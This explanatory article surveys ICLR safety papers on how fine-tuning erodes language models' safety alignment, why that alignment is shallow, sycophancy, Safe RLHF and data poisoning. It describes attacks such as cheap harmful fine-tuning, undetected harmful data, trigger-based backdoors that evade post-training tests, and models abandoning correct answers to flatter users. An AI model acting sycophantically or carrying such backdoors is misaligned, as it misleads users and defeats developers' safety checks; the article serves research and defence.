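# Language model safety and alignment papers at ICLR 2024 and 2025

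## How language model safety became a main-programme subject at ICLR

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is a yearly machine learning conference that focuses on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, founded it in 2012, according to the encyclopedia entry *International Conference on Learning Representations*. Researchers in this field publish mostly at conferences, so a paper on the programme of ICLR, or of its peers NeurIPS and ICML, counts as a full publication.

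In 2024 and 2025 ICLR accepted five papers that shaped how researchers think about the safety of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several concern safety alignment, the training that makes a model decline harmful requests and behave as its developers intend. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) showed that a small amount of further training can undo this alignment. *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) traced this and other weaknesses to safety training that changes mainly the first few words of an answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues) studied models' tendency to seek a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a false belief. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) scored helpfulness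 and harm separately during training. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues) compared feedback on a model's final answer with feedback on each step of its reasoning.

### From raw text to chat model

All five papers deal with some stage of the process of making a language model, which begins with pretraining. A developer trains a neural network on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible token, and training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that came next. A pretrained model writes fluently and has absorbed a good deal of knowledge, but it only continues text, so it may well follow a question with a list of further questions.

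Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. To make a chat model, developers continue next-token training on sample conversations in which an assistant answers usefully and refuses dangerous requests. Customers can also fine-tune models. By the time Qi and colleagues wrote their 2024 paper, Meta had released its Llama models openly and OpenAI offered fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo as a service.

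The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. (A reward model trained on people's comparisons also goes by the name preference model.) The usual training rule assumes that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of a person's choice:

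P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, people should choose A half the time. If A leads by one point, they should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

The chat model then learns by trial and error. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the chat model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a model trained hard against it will find answers that it overrates. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. In the standard form, training maximises the average of

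score(x, y) − β · log[ p(y given x) / p₀(y given x) ]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, p the probability that the model in training assigns to that answer and p₀ the probability that it assigned before RLHF began. A large β holds the model close to its old behaviour. A small one lets it chase the score.

Best-of-N uses a reward model without retraining the chat model. The developer draws N answers to one prompt from the chat model, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. With N = 1 the reward model has no influence. As N grows, the chosen answer increasingly reflects what the reward model scores highly, including answers it overrates. Best-of-N is therefore an easy way to examine a reward model, and both Sharma and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues used it for that purpose.

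### Reviewing in public

Since 2017, ICLR has run its reviewing on OpenReview, a public website. *Learning representations of learning representations* (2024) notes that anyone can read every ICLR submission there, including rejected ones, which most other leading conferences keep hidden.

The timetable in ICLR's *2024 Call for Papers* shows how a review round works. Authors had to submit their papers by 28 September 2023, and authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. The anonymous reviews went online on 10 November. Until 22 November, authors could reply and revise their papers, and any logged-in reader could join the discussion. The reviewers then conferred with the area chairs, researchers who oversee batches of papers, and decisions followed on 15 January 2024. ICLR then revealed who had written each submission, including the rejected ones.

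Accepted papers have one of three ranks in the main programme. Most are posters, which authors present beside a printed sheet. A spotlight is a poster that the organisers single out, and an oral is a talk; Qi and colleagues had fifteen minutes for theirs. Paper Copilot, a site that compiles conference statistics, counted 7,304 submissions in 2024, of which 1,807 became posters, 367 spotlights and 86 orals, or about one oral for every 85 submissions.

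ICLR lasts five days, and the last two are for workshops, whose organisers issue their own calls and choose their own papers. Under ICLR's 2025 *Call for Papers*, authors could submit work to the main conference that they had already presented at a workshop, because workshops publish no proceedings. New subjects often appear at workshops first. ICLR's 2024 workshops included one on safety, "Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models". The five papers went through the main conference's own review process.

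### How much of the growth was safety?

ICLR grew quickly in these years. Attendance rose from 3,758 in Kigali in 2023 to 6,533 in Vienna in 2024 and 11,039 in Singapore in 2025, according to ICLR's *2025 Fact Sheet* (2025). The data in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) show that submissions rose from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025, while the acceptance rate stayed between 26% and 33%. In 2026 attendance fell to 9,954, including 2,900 people online, but submissions rose another 68%, to 19,525, according to ICLR (2026).

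ICLR's attendance nearly tripled in two years, which would be expected to bring growth in every subject, so these totals are weak evidence about safety in particular. The official subject areas are better evidence. ICLR's *2023 Call for Papers* listed safety with fairness, privacy, interpretability and explainability in a long entry on the "societal considerations of representation learning". The 2024 call shortened this to "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy", and the calls for 2025, 2026 and 2027 kept that wording. None of these lists includes the word "alignment".

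ICLR changed the name of the area covering safety in its submission form rather than in the call for papers. Authors who submit to ICLR pick a primary area from a menu on OpenReview. The menu for the 2024 conference still used the call's wording, as confirmed by a breakdown by area in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), a study of machine-written text in peer reviews. For the 2025 conference, which had a submission deadline of 1 October 2024, the area became "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations".

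By then the research was well under way. Authors had submitted their papers for ICLR 2023 in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ICLR 2024 was the first round open to authors who had seen it. All four of the 2024 papers were public by November 2023, when their reviews appeared. That was half a year before the meeting in Vienna and almost a year before ICLR added "alignment" to its menu.

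| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,758 | 6,533 | 11,039 | 9,954 |
| Submissions | 4,955 | 7,304 | 11,672 | 19,814 |
| Accepted papers | 1,575 | 2,260 | 3,703 | 5,340 |
| Orals | 91 | 86 | 213 | 223 |
| Submissions in the area covering safety | no count | 535 | no count | 1,512 |
| Papers with the keyword "Large Language Models" | no count | 223 | 488 | 1,053 |

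The participant numbers in the table come from ICLR. The numbers for submissions, acceptances and orals come from Paper Copilot, whose totals differ from the official ones by up to a few hundred. The count of 535 submissions on safety, fairness and privacy in 2024, about 7.3% of that year's total, comes from *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*. The only count for 2026 comes from a forum post, *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm* (root, 2025), which lists 1,512 of 19,658 submissions, or 7.7%. Submissions in the area grew 2.8-fold over those two years and total submissions grew 2.7-fold, so on these figures the area's share barely rose. Its share may have jumped between 2023 and 2024, but there is no count for 2023 to check this. The figures also don't include acceptances by area, so it is unclear whether reviewers were more or less favourable to safety papers than to others.

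The area also corresponds only roughly to language model safety. In 2025 it included *AlphaEdit*, a method for correcting facts stored in a model, and in 2026 it included a submission on attacking image-compression software. A 2025 paper on reward models for alignment was instead listed under "foundation or frontier models".

The material that people worked on did change. The exact keyword "Large Language Models" appeared on 223 papers in Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2024 Venue Overview*, and on 488 and 1,053 in the 2025 and 2026 overviews. That 4.7-fold rise was well ahead of the conference's own growth, though the count misses papers with "LLM" or another spelling. Safety research moved the same way. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which sorted safety papers from several conferences by subject, found that 55.9% of them in 2020 were about understanding how models work. By 2025 that share was 32.5%, and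 work on robustness, defences, capability control and threat modelling had risen from 18% to 60%. The study links the change to the spread of chat models, which brought red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults), alignment training and safeguards. It also warns that shares are unstable for any year with fewer than 50 safety papers, so the direction is more dependable than the exact percentages. Most of the five ICLR papers fit this newer pattern. They examine where training fails in the kind of chat model people were already using, or how to improve that training.

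At ICLR 2026 the area was the fourth largest on root's list, behind foundation models, computer vision and other perception work, and generative models. The conference's workshops included one on the safety and security of AI agents. No safety alignment paper won a top award that year. The papers honoured in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) were a theoretical paper on the transformer, the network design behind language models; a study of how models lose track in long conversations; and a paper on a training algorithm.

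### The standing of the five papers

Of the four 2024 papers, the one by Qi and colleagues was an oral and *Safe RLHF* by Dai and colleagues was a spotlight. The sycophancy paper by Sharma and colleagues and *Let's Verify Step by Step* were posters.

The 2025 paper by Qi, Panda and colleagues received scores of 10, 8, 10 and 10 out of 10 from its four reviewers. Its average of 9.5 was the highest of any submission that year, compared with an overall average of 5.14 after discussion. The paper then became one of three Outstanding Papers. ICLR's committee of nine started with 36 papers that area chairs had recommended or that had exceptional scores. Committee members picked finalists, which the whole committee then read and ranked on factors such as theoretical insight, practical impact, writing and experimental rigour. The other two winners were *AlphaEdit* and a study of what happens inside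 a language model during fine-tuning, so all three awards went to work on altering a model after pretraining.

These are signs that specialists found a paper careful and important, but they are much weaker evidence that its result is true. Reviewers do not normally rerun a paper's experiments, and ICLR does not require them to read the appendices, which contain much of the detail in experimental papers. Specialists also disagree with one another. The fine-tuning study that won the same award in 2025 received scores of 6, 8, 8 and 10. Even research on the quality of reviewing tends to measure something other than truth. For example, *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) assessed ICLR's process by how reproducible it was and by how well scores tracked a paper's later impact.

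ICLR organisers Kamath and colleagues called their own selection "inherently subjective" and liable to overlook excellent work. In the 2024 round, ICLR found plagiarism, duplicate submissions and evidence of collusion in a handful of cases among more than 7,000 submissions. The problems were worse in the 2026 round, when someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and published the identities of authors and reviewers. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. ICLR (2026) reset all scores to their values before the discussion and assigned new area chairs. These problems don't count against the five papers, but they are a reason to read a score as the opinion of three or four people at one moment.

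Another reason rank is a poor guide to lasting value is that ICLR assigns it before most other groups have had time to build on the work, so a poster can prove more valuable over time than an oral. The conference also gives a Test of Time award to papers from ten years earlier. The 2025 award went to the paper that introduced Adam, by then the default algorithm for training neural networks. The earliest of the five safety papers will be eligible in 2034.

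## How fine-tuning undoes safety training

In 2023 Qi and colleagues tested whether a chat model's refusals persist after customers fine-tune the model. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI keeps private, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a 7-billion-weight open model from Meta.

The test used 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies forbid. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5 against those policies, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5. The rate doesn't count answers graded 4, and a 5 doesn't establish that an answer would be useful in practice, which only specialists could judge. But the requests, grader and system prompt were the same before and after fine-tuning, so changes in the rate are more reliable than the rate itself.

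### How little training it takes

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. A hundred examples raised it to 91.8%. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.0% with a hundred. Safety training uses thousands or millions of examples, far more than the ten used here, which amounted to only five weight updates for Llama-2.

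The fine-tuned models also complied with kinds of requests that the examples had not covered, and they remained competent at ordinary tasks. In a 2024 policy brief for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the researchers concluded that this fine-tuning removes the guardrails from behaviour the model could already produce, rather than adding new undesirable behaviour.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety. One pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. (GPT-3.5 Turbo started higher here because the Alpaca tests used different standing instructions.) Dolly, a similar collection, raised the rates to 23.9% and 12.1%. Larger updates and smaller batches of examples weakened Llama's safety further. These effects are smaller than those of harmful examples,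 but customers who fine-tune on harmless data have no reason to expect them.

Qi and colleagues mixed refusals of harmful requests into the fine-tuning data. Adding 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning data was Alpaca, adding 500 refusals lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 lowered it only to 22.1%.

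Screening the data catches some attacks. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 21 of the 100 harmful answers, but GPT-4 flagged all 100 examples, so a better filter was already possible. However, the researchers also wrote ten examples that neither GPT-4 nor any other tool they tried flagged, and fine-tuning on these raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. Such filters also would not prevent the loss of safety from fine-tuning on Alpaca, because its examples are ordinary instructions and answers.

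A provider can instead test the model after training, but the test can miss a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. After training on 100 harmful examples with a trigger and 100 refusals without it, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on the normal test and 63.3% with the trigger.

### Why so few updates are enough

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning undoes safety training because that training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, a problem the paper calls shallow safety alignment.

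To show it they used KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the aligned model gives each possible next token t the probability p(t), and the unaligned model gives it q(t), then

KL(p, q) = the sum over all tokens t of p(t) · log[ p(t) / q(t) ]

The divergence is zero when the models agree exactly and grows as they differ more. Suppose an answer can open with only two words, "Sure" or "Sorry". The unaligned model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the aligned model gives them 1% and 99%, so the divergence is about 2.2. If the two models give 90% and 88% to the same word later in the answer, the divergence there is about 0.002.

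Qi, Panda and colleagues took a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests and computed the divergence between the aligned and unaligned models' next-word predictions at every position, for both Llama-2 and Google's Gemma. In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than afterwards. Further into a harmful answer, the aligned model predicted nearly the same next words as the unaligned model, which had no safety training.

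A short calculation shows why such a model looks safe and is easy to break. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest given first token)

Suppose that for the unaligned model these two numbers are 0.8 and 0.9, so their product is 0.72. If safety training lowers the first number to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the product falls to 0.0009 and the model passes its tests. But if anything restores the first number to 0.8, the product returns to 0.72, because the second number never changed.

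Even in unaligned models, safety depends heavily on how the response begins. Unaligned Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Making it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that to 2.1% without any safety training. Other refusals worked less well, and "I cannot" alone left the rate at 16.4%. Aligned Llama-2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, so its training could evidently have used the same shortcut. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and this rose to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

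Safety training mostly affects the first few words of a response because it rarely covers responses that begin harmfully. People who write sample refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer. In RLHF, the reward model scores only what the chat model writes, and once the chat model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for the reward model to penalise.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples most strongly changes the model's predictions for the first tokens of a response, which are the tokens its safety depends on. The changes are largest there because the aligned model assigns very low probability to the openings of these examples. In a run with 100 harmful examples, Llama-2's harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

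The explanation for harmless data is more tentative. Chat models learn to begin with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but task data usually starts with the answer, and this mismatch again produces large corrections at the opening. Qi, Panda and colleagues suggested that these corrections disturb the refusals as a side effect. Consistent with this, fine-tuning on a set of database-query tasks raised the harmfulness rate to 13.6% after the first ten updates and to 14.9% after more than 600.

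### Two remedies

If safety training is too shallow, one remedy is to teach the model to recover after it has started a harmful answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues did this by training Llama-2 further on 256 harmful requests, half the time placing up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. To preserve the model's usefulness, they mixed in ordinary instructions with its own earlier answers. When 40 harmful tokens were supplied, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 57.0% to 4.5%, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, barely changed, from 25.5% to 25.2%. Training on shorter harmful openings gave less protection against long ones. A version trained on at most five harmful tokens produced harmful continuations 3.0% of the time when given five, but 41.8% of the time when given 40.

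The model with deeper training also held up better under harmless fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning still broke it, and it ended at 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary Llama-2. This is a problem for the explanation as well as the remedy, because a model with deeper alignment should have lost much less if shallowness were the whole reason fine-tuning undoes safety training. The researchers say that shallowness doesn't account for every weakness.

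Their other remedy leaves the model alone and changes how fine-tuning works. At each position in a training example, ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model towards the next token with full force. The modified version multiplies that push by

weight = 2 / (1 + e^(β · [log p − log p₀]))

where p is the probability that the model in training gives the token and p₀ the probability that the aligned model gave it before fine-tuning. At the start the two are equal and the weight is 1. As p rises above p₀ the weight shrinks, and a larger β makes it shrink faster. If fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely as before, the weight is about 0.89 with β = 0.1 and about 0.02 with β = 2. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so that the opening stays close to the aligned model while the rest of the answer can change.

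| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmfulness rate after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | GSM8K accuracy after fine-tuning on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| Recovery training, then ordinary fine-tuning | 55.2% | 42.0% |
| Strong limit on the first five tokens only | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| Weak limit on every token (β = 0.1) | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| Strong limit on every token (β = 2) | 0.5% | 2.1% |

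The last three rows are the paper's best evidence that the opening tokens matter for fine-tuning. A weak limit on every token gives almost no protection, and a strong limit on every token prevents the model from learning its task. Limiting the first five tokens gives most of the protection and lowers the GSM8K score by about four points. Gemma's GSM8K score did not drop, and its harmfulness rate after harmful fine-tuning fell from 81.6% to 1.9%.

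The result depends on increasing the size of the updates gradually over the first ten steps. The weight starts at 1, so the first updates can otherwise do damage before the limit takes effect. Without the gradual increase, the rate was 29.1% instead of 4.6%. The method also requires control of the training. OpenAI could impose it on customers, but someone who has downloaded Llama-2 can use the ordinary procedure.

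### How the explanation has held up

Later researchers have mostly accepted the finding and argued about its cause. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to token-by-token training, which concentrates the training signal on early positions whatever the alignment method. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a similar theorem. A pretrained model already continues a harmful answer confidently once it is well under way, and the first alignment update hardly changes that. Later updates also have little effect because each starts from nearly the same point. The analysis suggests training models to break off harmful answers at arbitrarily late points, much as the recovery training did.

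According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal state separates harmful from harmless text more and more clearly as an answer goes on, so the information needed for a refusal is still there after the opening. This shows up mainly when one inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. A model can therefore continue a harmful answer even when its internal state distinguishes it from harmless text.

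Shallow alignment is also avoidable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in planned stages made the suppression of unsafe text 2.7 times as strong at tokens 20 to 100. The model in *ShallowDefend* (2026) assesses the conversation before it decides, and the changes from its training are spread across that assessment. Both papers still treat shallow alignment as the normal result of standard methods.

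*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) lists several explanations of the weakness from the recent literature besides token position. One is that safety depends on a small fraction of a model's neurons, another is that a single direction in its internal activity controls refusal, and a third is that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards their pretraining. These accounts can all be true, and any of them might help explain why the recovery-trained model still reached 55.2%.

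### Damage beyond lost refusals

Later work suggests that fine-tuning can do more than remove guardrails. In 2025 Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, stress that the effect is broad but varies from question to question. They also found that fine-tuning moved the model's internal activity in similar directions on the training prompts and the test questions, which fits a general change in the model. Shallow alignment doesn't readily explain misbehavior on ordinary questions, because these call for no refusal that fine-tuning could remove. Qi and colleagues could not have detected emergent misalignment with their 330 requests, because they measured only compliance.

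Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (November 2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can make poisoned data more effective. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on poisoned examples that all carried a trigger. With the trigger present, 6.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, against 4.3% before any training. When they used the same total number of examples but made only 20% poisoned and the rest clean, the figure rose to 15.7%. Without the trigger, 4.5% of this second model's answers were misaligned. In a harmless version of the experiment, where the model was trained to answer in German, 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect by themselves. With 100,000 clean examples added, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when the trigger was present.

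Clarke and colleagues suggest that when all the training data is poisoned, the trigger and the training task always occur together, so the model can learn to associate the behaviour with the task, which is absent from later conversations. Clean examples show the task without the behaviour, so only the trigger predicts it. The clean data therefore has to resemble the poisoned data. When they used mathematics problems as the clean data instead, the misalignment rate was 6.0%, no higher than with poisoned data alone.

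This means that a provider can't judge a batch of data by testing it in isolation, or assume that dilution makes it safe. The evidence comes from small models and data that the researchers built for the purpose, and the misalignment figures are the highest each run reached during training. These findings don't overturn the 2024 result that mixing in refusals reduced harm on ordinary requests.

### What providers do now

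OpenAI and Microsoft both check fine-tuned models before customers can use them. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each finished model in 13 safety categories and blocks it if too many answers fail in any category. OpenAI also screens the training data. In the forum post *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer quotes OpenAI's rejection of a file and complains that the company had accepted the same data for GPT-3.5. Microsoft also scans the data before training and tests the model afterwards in a simulated conversation, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*.

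Testing the finished model is the more useful check because it can catch harm from data that looks innocent, including the Alpaca case. It can still miss backdoors, since the provider doesn't know which trigger to try. Neither company's documentation mentions limiting how much fine-tuning can change the opening tokens, although both control the training and could do so.

OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, it shut out organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 and will end new training jobs for everyone else on 6 January 2027. The page gives no reason, so there is no basis for crediting safety research with the decision. Other companies still offer fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) said that existing customers could keep training those models, and AWS's *Customize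 a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

None of these checks applies to open-weight models, which users can download and train on their own machines, so the safeguard has to be in the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues attempted this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which also appeared at ICLR 2025. During safety training, they repeatedly simulated a harmful fine-tuning run and adjusted the original weights so that even the attacked copy would tend to refuse. They reported that it was the first method to withstand their own demanding tests. However, Kuo, Smith and Yadav report in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) that earlier work had defeated such safeguards with small changes to the fine-tuning, and that simple methods without any fine-tuning also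 weaken them.

If users can remove a model's refusals, the important question is how dangerous the model is without them. In July 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found little public sign that leading open-weight developers were testing for this. At least one company, Thinking Machines, has since done so. Before releasing its Inkling models in 2026, it trained versions of them to comply with harmful requests and measured their abilities in areas such as biology and cyberattacks. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, these versions were comparable to open models already available, so the company went ahead with the release. It accepts that this reasoning will weaken as its models approach the frontier. It is therefore also interested in removing dangerous specialist knowledge from pretraining data so that fine-tuning has less to uncover, though a capable enough model might infer the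 missing knowledge.

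## What human ratings teach a model: sycophancy and Safe RLHF

RLHF rewards answers that people rate highly, and people sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them, so the training can make a model sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues looked for this sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat.

### Four tests of sycophancy

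The researchers asked each assistant to comment on mathematics solutions, arguments and poems. They then repeated the request with a remark such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument", and GPT-4 judged whether the comments had become more positive. The assistants consistently praised a text more when the user said they liked it or had written it, and less when the user said they disliked it.

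The researchers tested whether assistants stand by correct answers by replying, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Assistants also changed correct answers to wrong ones, even after saying they were highly confident.

Users could also lower a model's accuracy by suggesting a wrong answer along with the question, while saying they were unsure of it. Accuracy fell by up to 27%. Llama 2 had the largest drop, and GPT-4 was the most robust.

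The last test used 15 famous poems that every assistant could attribute correctly. In 300 prompts, the researchers credited the poems to the wrong poets and asked for an analysis. The assistants often repeated the error. Claude 2, for example, analysed a poem by John Donne as the work of Sylvia Plath.

Some deference is reasonable, because a user may have information the model lacks. But the user in the second test objected without giving a reason, and the assistants in the poetry test already had the right answer.

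### Do raters prefer agreement?

All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues examined the feedback itself. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, in which people had chosen the more helpful answer of each pair. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature mattered:

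P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Here φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and α is the feature's weight. If the answers differ on only one feature and its weight is 0.24, people should choose the answer with more of it 56% of the time.

Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people chose. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen. No feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, so raters did not simply reward flattery. But reinforcement learning can amplify a small preference if it is consistent. Together, the 23 features predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. The method is limited because GPT-4 supplied the features, and a correlation doesn't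 prove that agreement caused people's choices.

A more direct experiment used 266 common misconceptions and compared three responses to each: a persuasive sycophantic answer that agreed with the user, a bare correction, and a correction with an explanation. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the model's bias toward sycophancy, because a bare correction such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me" is a poor answer in other ways. The correction with an explanation was a fairer comparison and usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The sycophantic answers were also unusually strong, since the researchers had picked each from 4,096 attempts.

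Human raters also preferred the full explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the false beliefs themselves and could not look anything up, so the experiment tested whether they could recognise the truth more than whether they liked being agreed with. Sharma and colleagues concluded that developers need to go beyond unaided ratings by non-experts. One way is process supervision, in which people check each step of a model's reasoning.

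Other results suggest that human preferences are not the only cause. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. Reinforcement learning then made it give more biased feedback and repeat users' mistakes more often. But best-of-N sampling with the same preference model made an earlier Claude repeat users' mistakes less often and adjust its answers less to match their beliefs. The preference model evidently also rewarded qualities that sometimes reduced sycophancy.

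The researchers also placed a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation that the preference model scored. With this change, best-of-N sampling consistently selected less sycophantic answers than before, which suggests that the original model had some ability to recognise truthful answers but gave truth too little weight.

### Separating help from harm

A single rating also mixes helpfulness with harm. Instructions for committing a crime are more helpful to the person who asked than a refusal, but they are also more harmful. A rater who must pick the better response overall has to decide how much each quality counts, and raters will disagree about that.

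In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues had raters mark each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The raters agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, R. The harm judgements train a cost model, C, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Its training loss for a pair of answers is

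−log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two answers, and s is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term teaches the model to rank the answers. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it, which gives zero a meaning that an ordinary preference model lacks. In the first round of training, the cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe. A model trained only on the rankings managed 55.4%, little better than chance.

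Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. That is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so Safe RLHF limits the average instead:

maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

The margin d makes the limit stricter. With d = 3, the average cost must be −3 or lower. To enforce the limit, the training procedure scores each answer by R − λC, where the multiplier λ sets how much the cost C counts against the reward R.

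Suppose, using invented numbers, that a refusal has R = 1 and C = −3, and a harmful answer has R = 4 and C = 5. The refusal scores 1 + 3λ and the harmful answer scores 4 − 5λ. At λ = 0, the harmful answer scores higher, 4 to 1. The scores are equal at λ = 0.375, and above that the refusal scores higher. At λ = 1, the refusal scores 4 and the harmful answer scores −1.

The developer doesn't have to guess the right λ. Training alternates between updating the chat model and updating λ by the rule

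log λ(new) = log λ(old) + α · λ(old) · (average C + d)

where α sets the speed of adjustment. If λ is 1, α is 0.04 and the average is 2 above the limit, λ rises to about 1.08. If the average is 2 below the limit, λ falls to about 0.92. Harm therefore becomes more expensive as long as the model breaks the limit, and cheaper once it has room to spare, so that training can concentrate on helpfulness again.

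### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues applied Safe RLHF three times to Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's first LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model and added successful attacks to the training prompts. Human raters found 53.08% of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's.

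The final model was also more helpful. The researchers had people and GPT-4 compare the models' answers, then converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. In the human comparisons, the final model gained 364 points over Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means it would beat Alpaca about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. In GPT-4's comparisons, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

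Alpaca was easy to improve because it answered about half the prompts harmfully. Some of the test prompts also came from the same rounds of attacks that supplied training prompts, though the researchers kept the two sets separate. The low final rate of harmful answers is therefore weaker evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar attacks.

Comparisons with other methods show more clearly what the separate models contributed. Ordinary RLHF, using first-round answers and a single overall preference, made the model notably more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. The researchers also tried seven fixed values of λ, from 0.01 to 100. Extreme values sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate values of 1 and 2 did worse than an adjustable λ.

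The limit on average cost still permits individual harmful answers. Nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 10 average −3.5, which satisfies the limit even with a margin of 3. Safe RLHF's experiments covered only single text exchanges. Safe RLHF-V, a 2025 successor, extends the separate reward and cost models to systems that take images as well as text.

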